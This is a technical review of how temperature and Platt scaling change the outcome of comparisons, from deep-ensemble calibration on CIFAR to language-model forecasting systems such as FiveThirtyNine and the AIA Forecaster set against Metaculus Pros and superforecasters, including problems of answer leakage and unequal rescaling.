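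Each AUC is based on the method's own errors, but the error rates were similar (6.6% for dropout and 6.4% for augmentation), so this probably distorts the comparison only slightly. A fairer comparison withholds the same share of pixels for both methods. With the most uncertain 25% of each image withheld, the error rate on the remaining pixels was 3.8% for dropout and 1.3% for augmentation. Rescaling by a temperature could not have produced that gap, but some of it may come from Maganti's use of a different uncertainty formula for each method.

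### Ensembles of calibrated networks

Averaging different calibrated forecasts makes the result underconfident, and this also applies to neural networks. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derive a version for yes-or-no classifiers. They take a network's Brier score and subtract the average of p(1 − p), which is the expected score if the network's probabilities p were right. The difference is zero for a calibrated network, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. Averaging networks whose predictions differ always lowers this difference, and larger disagreements between the predictions lower it more, so averaging can correct overconfidence.

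They tested this on the full CIFAR-100 dataset. The Brier scores below add the squared errors over all 100 categories.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 | 0.411 |
| Ensemble | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| One network, scaled | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 | 0.396 |
| Ensemble of scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 | 0.331 |
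| Ensemble, scaled after averaging | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 | 0.303 |

Ensembling does not always improve calibration, although the first two rows could suggest that it does. When the individual networks were well calibrated, averaging them raised the ECE from 2.1% to 13.2%. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) reached the same conclusion from theory and from its own tests on CIFAR-100.

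Most of the deep ensemble's gain in the table remains after temperature scaling. Without scaling, ensembling improves the Brier score by 0.103. When the single network and the averaged ensemble are both scaled, the improvement is 0.093, so about 90% of the gain remains. For the log score, the gain shrinks from 0.39 to 0.30, so about 77% remains. The ensemble's gain here therefore comes mostly from better information, as the rise in accuracy suggests. Scaling the networks before averaging, without then scaling the ensemble, would have understated the Brier score gain at 0.065.

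Rahaman and Thiery also studied networks trained with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels and tends to make networks underconfident. With 1,000 training images from CIFAR-10, an ensemble of 15 networks had a higher ECE than a single network (13.9% versus 7.3%), although its Brier score was better (0.432 versus 0.464). Temperature scaling the ensemble's averaged predictions cut the ECE to 3.2% and improved the Brier score further, to 0.406.

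*JUCAL* (2026) argues that one temperature may not be enough for an ensemble. An ensemble can be uncertain because the image is ambiguous or because its networks have learned different things, and a single temperature scales both kinds of uncertainty together. *JUCAL* fits a separate factor for each, so it can increase one while reducing the other. Unlike a recalibration map, its correction depends on how much the networks disagree as well as on their average prediction. Two images with the same average prediction can therefore receive different corrections, which may improve discrimination as well as calibration.

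### Choosing between versions of a network

Researchers also compare versions of a single network during development, for example to decide how long to train it. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (Ranjan, Garg and colleagues, 2024) found that these rankings often change after common processing steps. The paper studied temperature scaling, ensembling and averaging a network's weights from different points in training. In a post-hoc reversal, one version scores no better than another at first but scores better once both have gone through the same steps.

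One test used satellite photographs to compare three schedules for the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. After 50 epochs (passes through the training data), temperature scaling alone reversed the order of two schedules on the log score. With weight averaging or ensembling, the worst schedule became the best. These two methods can change which answers the network gives, so this reversal does not mean that the original ranking reflected only a difference in scale.

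Reversals were most common when many training labels were wrong. Once a network has fitted a training image, further training can still reduce the loss by making the network's outputs more extreme, so it becomes more overconfident. In a version of CIFAR-10 with about 40% wrong labels, the best temperature rose steadily during training. The log score on test images can then get worse even while accuracy on them is still improving. Temperature scaling largely removes this mismatch between log score and accuracy.

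Ranjan and colleagues recommend choosing the version that scores best after the processing steps. For an ensemble on the satellite photographs, this gave a log score of 1.305 and an error rate of 34.9%. Choosing by the raw score and then applying the same steps gave 1.494 and 38.0%. On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, the two approaches gave almost the same log score (0.233 against 0.234).

Berta and colleagues tested the simplest form of this idea, which stops training when the log score after temperature scaling is lowest. On three image datasets, this usually gave a better final log score than stopping when the log score before scaling was lowest, with both final networks temperature-scaled. It also helped on most of the 65 larger datasets in a collection of 196 tabular datasets. Results on small or easy datasets were noisier and less clear.

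They also cite a 2021 study by Wang and colleagues in which changing the training loss improved calibration before recalibration but not after. A paper that compared such loss functions without temperature scaling could report a calibration gain that scaling would have provided anyway.

### Recent comparisons that scale every method

Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, found a reversal in labelling the emotions in Reddit comments, a task where people often disagree. Their new method trains a small classifier on top of a fixed language model, saves 30 versions of the classifier during a single training run, and averages their predictions. They compared this method with an ordinary classifier, dropout and a deep ensemble, all using the same language model.

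The predicted probabilities were meant to match the share of annotators who chose each emotion. The table gives the distance between the two (zero is a perfect match) for the versions trained on those shares. The temperatures were fitted separately to the majority label.

| Method | Fitted temperature | Distance before scaling | Distance after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
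| Ordinary classifier | 0.70 | 0.534 | 0.482 | 0.788 | 0.776 |
| Dropout | 0.68 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.790 | 0.771 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.69 | 0.527 | 0.470 | 0.779 | 0.760 |
| New method | 2.02 | 0.490 | 0.528 | 0.826 | 0.788 |

The new method matched the annotators best before temperature scaling and worst afterwards. Inoshita and Ueno conclude that matching annotators and being calibrated on the majority label are separate goals, and recommend reporting both.

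The temperatures suggest another explanation for the new method's original lead. The three baselines had temperatures below 1, which make predictions bolder, so they were underconfident about the majority label, while the new method was overconfident. With only three to five annotators per comment, the votes often fall on one or two emotions, and bolder predictions may match that pattern better. After scaling, all three baselines beat even the new method's unscaled distance of 0.490. A fairer test would fit every method's temperature to the share of annotators who chose each emotion, which might also improve the new method's score.

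The new method remained better than the deep ensemble at identifying which answers to withhold. Its error rate, averaged over different shares of withheld answers, was 46.3%, compared with 47.6% for the ensemble. This measure depends on how the answers rank by confidence, which scaling barely changed.

*Two Birds with One Stone* (2025) proposes an uncertainty method for graph data, such as molecules, and applies temperature scaling to every method in one of its tests. The new method had the lowest ECE both before and after scaling. But the ordinary networks still had ECEs of 11–18% after scaling, so a single temperature left much of their miscalibration in place. A lower ECE is also weak evidence that the new method's predictions are better informed.

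Other researchers treat temperature scaling as an alternative to the methods they study. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests models trained on satellite and other geographical data, compares an unscaled classifier, a temperature-scaled classifier and an ensemble of five classifiers whose averaged probabilities it does not scale. This design can mislead. In the CIFAR-100 results above, a scaled single network has a lower ECE than an unscaled ensemble (2.1% against 5.9%) but a worse Brier score (0.396 against 0.308). Scaling the ensemble as well would separate the benefit of averaging from the benefit of a better temperature.

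Most of the results above come from test data similar to the data used to fit the temperature. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, calls temperature scaling a strong baseline that takes almost no extra work, but warns that a recalibrated network can still be confidently wrong when the data change. Sometimes the correction still works on changed data. When Rahaman and Thiery tested their mixup ensemble on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, scaling cut its ECE from 15.1% to 1.7%. But noise often makes networks more overconfident, which may have offset some of the underconfidence from mixup and averaging. An ensemble already overconfident on clean images might do much worse on noisy ones if it kept the temperature fitted to clean images.

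## Language-model forecasters compared with human crowds

Researchers who compare neural networks can fit a temperature for every method, because they control all the outputs. But when developers compare an AI forecaster with people, they commonly rescale their system's probabilities as a last step and leave the human forecasts unchanged.

Comparing a model's rescaled forecasts with a crowd's unadjusted ones is fair if the goal is to choose the more accurate of two published forecasts. But a test of whether the model's forecasts contain more information about the future than the crowd's should apply the same correction to both, because anyone can rescale a crowd's forecasts too.

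The result also depends on which people the models are compared with. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested leading language models on 464 Metaculus questions. The models' Brier scores appeared better than the human crowd's but were significantly worse than a group of experts'.

### FiveThirtyNine against the Metaculus crowd

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, announced a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. The bot uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to search for news, summarise the key facts, weigh reasons for and against the event, and estimate its probability. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested it on 177 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, they called it superhuman because it did about as well as a crowd of experienced forecasters, and crowds usually beat individuals.

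| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| FiveThirtyNine, unscaled | 0.0999 |
| Metaculus crowd, unscaled | 0.0952 |
| FiveThirtyNine after Platt scaling | 0.0934 |

The unscaled bot lost to the crowd by 0.0047. Platt scaling improved its score by 0.0065, which put it ahead by 0.0018. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, objected that the crowd had not received the same treatment and asked whether the bot would still win if it had. (The company disclosed a conflict of interest, since a simple bot that outperformed people would undercut its own product.)

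A small correction would restore the crowd's lead, since probabilities that are typically about four percentage points off worsen a forecaster's score by 0.0018. In the dispute over pooling, rescaling improved Metaculus crowds' scores by more than this, but the participants in the dispute chose the multiplier in hindsight, and more recent crowds were better calibrated. It therefore remains unknown whether the bot would outperform a rescaled crowd.

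The announcement reported accuracy of 87.7% for the bot and 87.0% for the crowd. If accuracy means the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, stretching the log-odds cannot change it. However, the difference is about one question out of 177, which is smaller than the 1.4-point margin of error that Phan and colleagues gave.

### Leaked answers are a separate problem

Critics also argued that the bot might have seen some of the answers. Phan and colleagues had restricted it to articles published before a set date, but search engines often return pages that their publishers updated later. One critic searched for news of an Israeli attack on Iran, the subject of a test question, and found an article dated August 2022 that contained updates from April 2024.

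Danny Halawi, who had led an earlier study of language-model forecasting, ran the project's code on 324 new questions, all opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141. The crowd also did worse than on the original questions, so the new ones were harder, but the bot now trailed the crowd by 0.054. Platt scaling had improved the score by only 0.0065 on the original questions, so a missing or badly fitted correction is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

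Leakage and uneven scaling need different tests. A bot with access to the answers can distinguish events that happened from events that did not, so its advantage remains after recalibration. Asking questions before anyone knows the answers prevents leakage, but the comparison can still favour whichever side has its forecasts rescaled.

Leakage can also distort the correction. If a bot finds the answer to some questions but hedges anyway, it will look underconfident. The multiplier that fits its past forecasts will then be too large for forecasts made before the answer is available.

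### The AIA Forecaster against superforecasters

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from a laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents search the news and forecast independently, and a supervisor agent investigates their disagreements. Finally, the system multiplies the log-odds by √3, because the models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%.

The questions came from ForecastBench, a benchmark that takes about half its questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites and the rest from data series such as share prices. The original version also includes forecasts from superforecasters and a survey of the public. The human scores below are for the median forecast on each question.

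| ForecastBench questions | AIA Forecaster | Superforecasters | Public | p-value, AIA against superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 498 in the original version | 0.1076 | 0.1110 | 0.1451 | 0.15 |
| 602 in an updated version | 0.1099 | 0.1152 | 0.1510 | 0.09 |
| 76 from prediction markets (part of the 498) | 0.0753 | 0.0740 | 0.1035 | 0.43 |

So far, this comparison has the same flaw as the FiveThirtyNine one, because only the system's forecasts were rescaled. Before rescaling, the plain average of the ten agents' forecasts scored 0.1140 on the 498 questions, and the version with the supervisor's changes scored 0.1125. Both are worse than the superforecasters' 0.1110.

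Citing FutureSearch's criticism, Alur and colleagues then rescaled the superforecasters' forecasts as well, trying a range of multipliers on each side's log-odds. The best multiplier was 1.72 for the superforecasters and 2.27 for the system, so both were underconfident on these questions, the system more so. The system stayed ahead across a wide range of multipliers. With its usual multiplier of √3, it beat the superforecasters even at their best multiplier.

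Since √3 is about 1.73, that last comparison gives both sides almost the same multiplier. It slightly favours the people, because 1.72 was their best value in hindsight, while the system would have done better with 2.27. Giving each side its own best multiplier would increase the system's lead a little.

The superforecasters' underconfidence therefore does not explain why the system scored better on these questions. Comparing both sides without rescaling would have misled in the other direction by putting the superforecasters first. Raw scores hid Method C's advantage in the same way in the earlier three-method example.

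### What rescaling the superforecasters leaves open

The lead was only 0.0034 before Alur and colleagues rescaled the superforecasters' forecasts, and it must be smaller with the best multiplier, which by definition improves the superforecasters' score. The p-value of 0.15 is for the original lead, and Alur and colleagues give none for the rescaled comparison. They describe the two sides as statistically indistinguishable, but that does not show that they are equally good. With 498 questions, a modest advantage for either side could have gone undetected.

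The result also depends on which questions are used to fit the multiplier. When Alur and colleagues fitted it on an older set, the system scored 0.1104, only 0.0006 better than the superforecasters' unscaled forecasts. A rescaled human median might well have beaten the system.

The correction stretched the models' and the crowd's forecasts but did not shift them, so full Platt scaling, which does both, could still change the gap if one side's probabilities were too high overall.

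The human baseline is the median forecast of about eight superforecasters per question, and sometimes only three. Satopää and colleagues found that teams of superforecasters in the ACE tournament needed little or no extremizing, so a best multiplier of 1.72 is surprisingly high. Perhaps these superforecasters shared less of their information, or perhaps bolder forecasts happened to score better on these questions. More forecasters, or a better way of pooling their forecasts, might also have added information that rescaling the median cannot.

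The test was also retrospective. The system searched for news after many of the questions had resolved, while the superforecasters did not know the outcomes. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of search results revealed later information. They replaced the forecast with 50% on every question where an automated judge had flagged leaks in at least five responses. This worsened the score of a version without the supervisor or scaling from 0.1159 to 0.1166, a change about a fifth as large as the system's reported lead. However, the judge missed 9 of the 25 leaks that people found in a sample of 502 responses.

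A live test avoided the problem but was much smaller. On 64 prediction markets that closed in August 2025, the system scored 0.1002 and the market price scored 0.1111. Alur and colleagues say that 64 markets are too few to tell the two apart. The test also included no superforecasters.

### ForecastBench's leaderboard and access to market prices

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, has reported results less favourable to AI. Its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the gap at 0.017 in the superforecasters' favour. A preview of Grok 4.20, run in October 2025, scored 0.102. Extending the trend, the institute projected that models would catch up around November 2026 (95% interval: January 2026 to November 2027). Metaculus has cited the ForecastBench leaderboard as a reason to doubt that any system had already matched superforecasters.

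Rescaling alone would probably not close a gap of 0.017. It improved FiveThirtyNine's score by 0.0065 and the score of the AIA agents' average forecast by 0.0064, and it could improve superforecasters' scores too. Some teams on the leaderboard may also rescale their forecasts already, which would leave less to correct.

The leaderboard's scoring makes the effect of scale harder to see. The latest models answered none of the superforecasters' original questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute uses a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that this score penalises poor forecasts less on hard questions and gives less credit for good forecasts on easy ones. It doesn't adjust for a forecaster's underconfidence, which worsens the score more on some questions than on others. If a forecaster reports half the log-odds its information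 justifies, its expected Brier score rises by 0.019 when the right forecast is 95%, but by only 0.002 when it is 60%. Two equally underconfident forecasters could therefore be penalised by different amounts because they answered different questions.

The same evidence is missing for comparisons with the public. The average forecast in ForecastBench's public survey scored 0.1586, compared with 0.133 for the best language model in the benchmark's original study (lower is better). Turner and colleagues improved the score of volunteers' average forecasts by 21.9% by recalibrating them. The same improvement would bring the public's score to 0.124, ahead of that model. The questions and people were different, so this shows only that recalibration could have a large enough effect to change which forecast scores better.

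Comparisons are unfair in a different way when some systems receive the current price of a prediction market in their prompt. Alur and colleagues measured the effect of this access on the 76 market questions.

| Forecast | Brier score without the price | Brier score with the price |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, no search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Language model with search | 0.085 | 0.075 |
| Market price alone | | 0.096 |

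The best overall system in ForecastBench's original study scored about 0.11 on these questions, although it had the market price and would have scored better by submitting that price as its forecast.

A market price reflects what many traders know, so a forecast that uses it is partly human. Recalibration cannot remove this advantage, because the price adds information. The AIA system almost tied with the superforecasters' score of 0.074 when it used the price, but was 0.011 behind when it didn't. The superforecasters may have looked up prices too, so the comparison without the price is not necessarily fairer.

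Market prices were harder to beat on a set of 322 heavily traded markets, with five forecast dates for each. The market scored 0.1106 and the system 0.1258, where lower is better. A weighted average of the two scored 0.106, which Alur and colleagues interpret as evidence that the system had information the market did not. They may be right, but averaging can also make prices less extreme, and if the prices were overconfident, some of the gain could come from that. A stronger test of whether the system added information would be whether the average also beats a recalibrated price.

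### Metaculus bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus avoids leaked answers by running tournaments on questions that have not yet resolved. It compares the best bots with ten Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their records on the site. The bots' head-to-head score on a question is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened)

A negative average means that the Pros did better. Metaculus gives these results for the five tournaments that included Pros.

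| Tournament | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The early gaps partly reflect question type. The 2024 tournaments had only yes-or-no questions. Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions in 2025, and notes that the Pros' lead tends to be larger on these.

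In spring 2026 the Pros led by 1.25 points per question over 99 questions, but the lead was not statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.247). On yes-or-no questions, Metaculus used the plain median of each team's forecasts and recalibrated neither. Each team's score still depends on both its knowledge and how extreme its probabilities were.

The two teams' individual forecasts were also treated less equally. Bot makers could rescale their own bots' forecasts, though those who answered a survey disagreed about whether this helps. The Pros could see and discuss one another's forecasts, so their median probably lost less of the group's information than the median of forecasters working alone would.

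### Bias and boldness in the 2024 tournaments

*Can AI Outpredict Humans?*, by Metaculus, reports that bots in the first tournament expected too many events to happen. Events to which they gave a 29% chance happened only 12% of the time. Replacing 29% with 12% would have gained the bots 8.3 points per question in that group. Correcting this bias toward "yes" requires lowering the forecasts as well as moving them away from 50% (extremizing). The bots gave probabilities between 70% and 75% on the five questions where they did worst against the Pros. All five resolved "no", so extremizing would have made those forecasts worse.

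The Pros also often gave forecasts below 2% or above 90%, while the bots stayed closer to 50%. Metaculus measured discrimination by subtracting the average forecast on questions that resolved "no" from the average on questions that resolved "yes". The difference was 36 points for the Pros and 21 for the bots, and Metaculus concluded that the bots were worse at distinguishing the two groups of questions.

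That measure depends on scale. The cautious and bold forecasters in the opening example have the same information, but their differences are 28 and 45 points. A gap between two forecasters on this measure is evidence of better knowledge only if both are well calibrated.

In the next tournament they were, at least roughly. Metaculus found both the top bot and the Pros' median well calibrated, with differences of 26 and 44 points. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the difference D determines the expected Brier score:

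Brier = r(1 − r)(1 − D)

where r is the base rate. About a third of the questions resolved "yes", so the formula gives roughly 0.16 for the bot and 0.12 for the Pros. Rescaling could not remove a gap like that, because neither side would have much miscalibration to correct. With only about 100 questions, calibration is hard to measure precisely, but this is good evidence that the Pros were better informed in late 2024.

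### Could recalibration change the order?

Metaculus later tested logistic recalibration, another name for Platt scaling, on bots' forecasts from the first two tournaments of 2025. It improved their Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions.

Head-to-head scores use the log score, so the gain in Brier score has to be converted. If a bot forecasts 33% when its information justifies 20%, correcting the error improves its expected Brier score by 0.017 and its head-to-head score by about 4 points. For other probabilities, an underconfidence error that worsens the Brier score by 0.016 typically lowers the head-to-head score by three to six points.

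On yes-or-no questions, the bot team trailed the Pros by 14.8 points in April–June 2025. A correction worth three to six points, applied only to the bots, would still have left the Pros well ahead. In spring 2026, the bots trailed by only 2.5 points on such questions, so the same correction would have put them ahead.

There are reasons to doubt that the bots would have gained as much in 2026. The 0.016 figure is for bots in general, and the best ten may be better calibrated than the rest. Taking their median also changes the scale. Newer models may hedge less, and some bot makers may already have applied the correction. The Pros' median might have improved too, as the superforecasters' did in the AIA comparison. The spring result therefore does not show which team was better informed.

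The pattern of wins is also consistent with a difference in boldness. The Pros outscored the bots on 64% of questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Suppose both teams have enough information to justify a forecast of 85%, but the Pros say 90% and the bots say 80%. The Pros win by 12 points on the 85% of questions where the outcome both teams favor occurs, and lose by 69 on the rest. The bots lose most of the questions but score 0.4 points higher on average. The Pros could also produce a similar pattern by having better information and a few unlucky misses, so win counts cannot separate the two explanations.

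The gap between Pros and bots was wider in the individual rankings than in the team comparison. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring 2026, although Metaculus warns that luck matters more when many individuals are compared. The best bot alone trailed the Pro team by 4.5 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed by about two points. Some of that improvement may come from a change of scale, since the median of several bots' forecasts can be more or less extreme than the top bot's forecast.

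By mid-2026, some observers thought the best bots and the best people were too close to separate. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* bases this view largely on Metaculus rankings, including a tournament in which people took the first two places and a bot from the startup Preseen came third. Those rankings use the forecasts as submitted, which is the right test for someone deciding whose forecasts to use. To learn who knows more, Metaculus could fit a separate calibration correction to each team's forecasts from earlier tournaments and apply it to that team's forecasts in the next tournament. However, the 2026 comparison had only 63 yes-or-no questions, and a correction fitted to the old bots might not suit the new ones, because both the bots and their models change between tournaments.

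## What each added component contributes in language-model forecasting systems

Developers of AI forecasters also compare versions of a system with and without an added part, such as a supervising model or a further round of training, to see whether it improves the forecasts. Here too, the part can improve the score just by making the probabilities more extreme, so a fair test also rescales the probabilities from the version without it.

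### Why language models hedge

According to Alur and colleagues, who built the AIA Forecaster, language models make forecasts that are too close to 50%. A model might give 60% when the evidence supports 85%, and it often gives only 95% when it is sure of an outcome. They suspect the cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models to give answers people prefer, but they did not test this. Changing the prompt did little to help.

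OpenAI's o3 model provides two examples. One question was whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle record a month later. In its reasoning, the model estimated the chance of a new record at about 0.13% a week, which implies a 99.4% chance that the old one survives the month, but its final forecast was 97%. The other question was whether an index of US corporate bonds would rise over a month. The model forecast a 60% chance, and the index rose.

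Neither example is strong evidence of hedging. The swimming question covered a month that included the Paris Olympics, where a new record was more likely than usual. The bond index rises in about 61% of months, according to the model's reasoning, so 60% may have been the right forecast. The AIA system's best multiplier of 2.27 on 498 questions is stronger evidence.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, however, tested GPT-5.1 with web search and found that multiplying its log-odds by √3 made its Brier score worse. The prompt had warned the model that the scoring would penalise overconfidence, which, if anything, should have encouraged it to hedge.

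The wording of a question also affects the forecast. The same researchers asked GPT-5.1 about events and, separately, about their negations. Each pair of forecasts should add up to 100%, but the root-mean-square error was about 22 percentage points. The forecasts for the negations were also less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.176 compared with 0.152 for the original questions.

A forecast of 50% can also come from the software rather than the model's judgment. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that records 50% when a run fails. If four runs give 95% and a fifth fails, the average falls from 95% to 86%.

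In early tests with the model Kimi K2.5, 82% of runs on prediction-market questions submitted a forecast when the system included a structured summary of the evidence, compared with only 6% without it. Most forecasts without the summary were therefore the default 50%. Murphy left these results, which seemed to show large gains from the summary, out of the main comparison.

### Averaging, supervision and rescaling in the AIA system

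Alur and colleagues tested the AIA system's parts on the same 498 questions.

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten forecasts | 0.1140 |
| Mean of ten, with the supervisor's changes | 0.1125 |
| Mean of ten, log-odds multiplied by √3 | 0.1076 |
| Log-odds pool of ten, multiplied by √3 | 0.1085 |

The supervisor runs new searches to resolve disagreements among the ten agents. It then revises the forecast and rates its confidence in the revision. The system uses the revision only if that confidence is high, and otherwise keeps the mean.

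This work improved the score by 0.0015. Multiplying the mean's log-odds by √3, which requires no reading, improved it by 0.0064, more than four times as much.

Alur and colleagues do not compare rescaled forecasts with and without the supervisor, so the supervisor's contribution to the final system is unknown. They report the score of 0.1076 twice, once for the complete system and once in a comparison of recalibration methods. The uncorrected score in that comparison is 0.1140, the same as the plain mean's. If the rescaled forecasts there are also plain means, the supervisor added nothing measurable after rescaling. If they include the supervisor's changes, the paper gives no score for a rescaled mean without them.

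Some of the 0.0015 improvement could come from more extreme forecasts. The supervisor replaces an average, which tends to be closer to 50%, with a single forecast. On 3.8% of questions, the supervised forecast was closer to the outcome than any of the ten originals. An average can't do this because it always lies within the range of the forecasts it combines. Either new evidence or a multiplier that makes the average more extreme can move a forecast outside that range.

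The supervisor's improvement over the mean could also be due to chance. Alur and colleagues report two scores for a single forecast on these questions, 0.1182 and 0.1199, which differ by more than that improvement. Means of ten forecasts vary less than single forecasts, but there is no significance test for the improvement.

Simpler supervisors did worse than the mean. One that tried to pick the best of the ten forecasts scored 0.1191, and one that combined them without new searches scored 0.1168, partly because language models gave too much weight to outliers. In preliminary tests, Murphy found that a supervisor like AIA's, with its own searches, also did worse than a plain mean.

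Letting the agents choose their own searches made a larger difference, improving the score by 0.0090 from 0.1230 without any search. Alur and colleagues rescaled neither version in this test, but on live markets the gap (0.361 without search and 0.100 with it) was far too large for rescaling to explain.

### What averaging repeated runs does

For any set of forecasts p₁ to p_K of the same event, with mean m and outcome y,

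average of (p_k − y)² = (m − y)² + average of (p_k − m)²

The mean forecast's Brier score is better than the average score of the individual forecasts by exactly the variance among those forecasts. This holds whatever the outcome, so the size of the gain measures only how much the runs disagree. In the AIA test, the gain of 0.0042 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points between runs on the same question.

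Some of that gain comes from correcting forecasts that noise has made more extreme. Recalibrating a single run could do the same, though it could not correct errors in how the forecasts are ordered. Alur and colleagues did not report a recalibrated single run, so their results don't separate the two effects.

Averaging probably explains only a small part of the multiplier's benefit, even though an average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident. For calibrated runs, the earlier slope formula becomes 1 plus the variance among runs divided by the variance of the means across questions. Assuming the means have a standard deviation of 25 points across questions, the slope is 1 + 0.0042/0.0625, or 1.07. The best multiplier of 2.27 implies much more underconfidence, so most of the underconfidence was probably already in o3's individual forecasts.

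The gain from √3 was close to the best available on these questions. Fitting the correction to the benchmark's other questions gave 0.1071, only 0.0005 better than √3. Isotonic regression, the flexible step function, scored 0.1097 when fitted the same way and 0.1134 when fitted on a different benchmark, the latter almost no better than the uncorrected mean.

### A method that trains forecasts to be consistent

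*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* asks directly whether its own improvement is just extremizing. Its method deals with contradictions such as giving a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. It works in three steps:

1. For each question, a language model writes related ones: the negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series in which each event implies the next.
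2. GPT-5.1 searches the web and forecasts each question separately, giving its reasons.
3. A smaller model reads all the forecasts and reasons in the group, about seven questions on average, and gives a new probability for each.

The researchers trained the smaller model on past questions with known outcomes. The training penalised inaccurate forecasts, contradictions between forecasts, and large departures from GPT-5.1's original forecasts. They then tested the model on 243 questions from prediction markets and 1,344 from data series, giving the two kinds equal weight. All the test questions were published after the training questions had resolved.

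| Version | Learns from outcomes | Reads the reasons | Brier score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | No | No | 0.1517 | |
| Full method | Yes | Yes | 0.1375 | −9.3% |
| No penalty for contradictions | Yes | Yes | 0.1370 | −9.7% |
| Ten runs of the same question instead of related questions | Yes | Yes | 0.1382 | −8.9% |
| GPT-5.1 instead of the trained model | No | Yes | 0.1428 | −5.8% |
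| Mean of ten runs | No | No | 0.1417 | −6.6% |
| Reasons removed | Yes | No | 0.1476 | −2.7% |
| Smallest change that removes all contradictions | No | No | 0.1474 | −2.8% |
| Forecasts pulled toward their group's average | No | No | 0.1503 | −0.9% |
| Log-odds multiplied by √3 | No | No | 0.1542 | +1.7% |

The method cut the three measures of contradiction by 83–90%, but the gain in consistency does not explain the improvement in accuracy. Removing the penalty for contradictions, or replacing the related questions with repeated runs of the same question, made no significant difference to the Brier score.

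### Why multiplying by √3 is a weak control

To test whether extremizing explained their gain, the researchers multiplied the original log-odds by √3. The score got worse, so strong underconfidence like that of the AIA system is unlikely to explain the gain. However, they tested only one amount of sharpening, and underconfident forecasts can still score worse if they are sharpened too much.

Suppose a model forecasts 76% when its evidence justifies 80%. Multiplying the forecast's log odds by about 1.2 would correct it and improve the expected Brier score. Multiplying them by √3 instead gives 88%, which is twice as far from 80% as the original forecast, and worsens the expected score by 0.005.

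The forecasts might also be overconfident or too high overall, and multiplying by √3 would correct neither fault.

In another of the paper's tests, the researchers multiplied every probability by the same number below 1, which improved the Brier score by 1.2%. They calculated that number from the variation between runs, without using the outcomes. The result suggests that a simple change of scale could improve these forecasts, even though multiplying by √3 could not. Platt scaling with a fitted slope and shift would have shown by how much, but the researchers tested only the fixed multiplier.

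They also applied the √3 multiplier to single runs, whereas Alur and colleagues applied it to means of ten. The gain from averaging GPT-5.1's runs implies that the runs differed by about ten percentage points, compared with 6.5 for o3. Variation that large makes single forecasts more extreme than they should be, which could hide underconfidence that would reappear in the mean, so the mean of ten might have improved with the same multiplier.

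### What the version without reasons shows

The version without reasons is a better control because its model could learn corrections from outcomes. The model saw the questions and GPT-5.1's forecasts, so it could learn to raise or lower forecasts, stretch them, or treat some topics differently. This version improved the Brier score by 2.7%, compared with 9.3% for the full method, a significant difference (p = 0.0002).

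Even the 2.7% improvement may not come from a change of scale. This version also used the forecasts for related questions, which can help cancel random errors. Adjusting the forecasts only as little as needed to remove all contradictions improved the score by about the same amount, without using any outcomes.

However, recalibration could have an effect larger than 2.7%. The training penalised departures from the original forecasts, and a language model might learn a simple correction less well than a fitted formula would. A test with Platt scaling would be useful.

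The untrained GPT-5.1 provides further evidence that the reasons matter, since it improved the score by 5.8% after reading them. It had not learned from any outcomes, so the gain cannot have come from a correction fitted to past results, though the model could still have changed how extreme the forecasts were.

The mean of ten runs is the strongest competitor. The full method beats it by 0.0042, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The comparison also favours the full method because it learned from outcomes, while the mean received no fitted correction. If recalibration improved the mean by 2.7%, its score would be 0.138, almost the same as the full method's. There is therefore good evidence that the full method improves on a single run by more than rescaling would, but not that it forecasts more accurately than a recalibrated mean of ten runs.

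### Separate corrections for each source of questions

Murphy's system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, searches the web in steps. After each step, it updates a structured summary containing a probability, the evidence for and against, and open questions. Murphy tested it on 400 cases from ForecastBench, whose questions come from nine sources.

A model may be miscalibrated in different ways on different sources, so Murphy extended Platt scaling with an offset for each one:

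new log-odds = a × (old log-odds) + b + offset for the source

The slope a and shift b are the same for all questions. A penalty on large offsets keeps the method from fitting too closely to sources with few questions.

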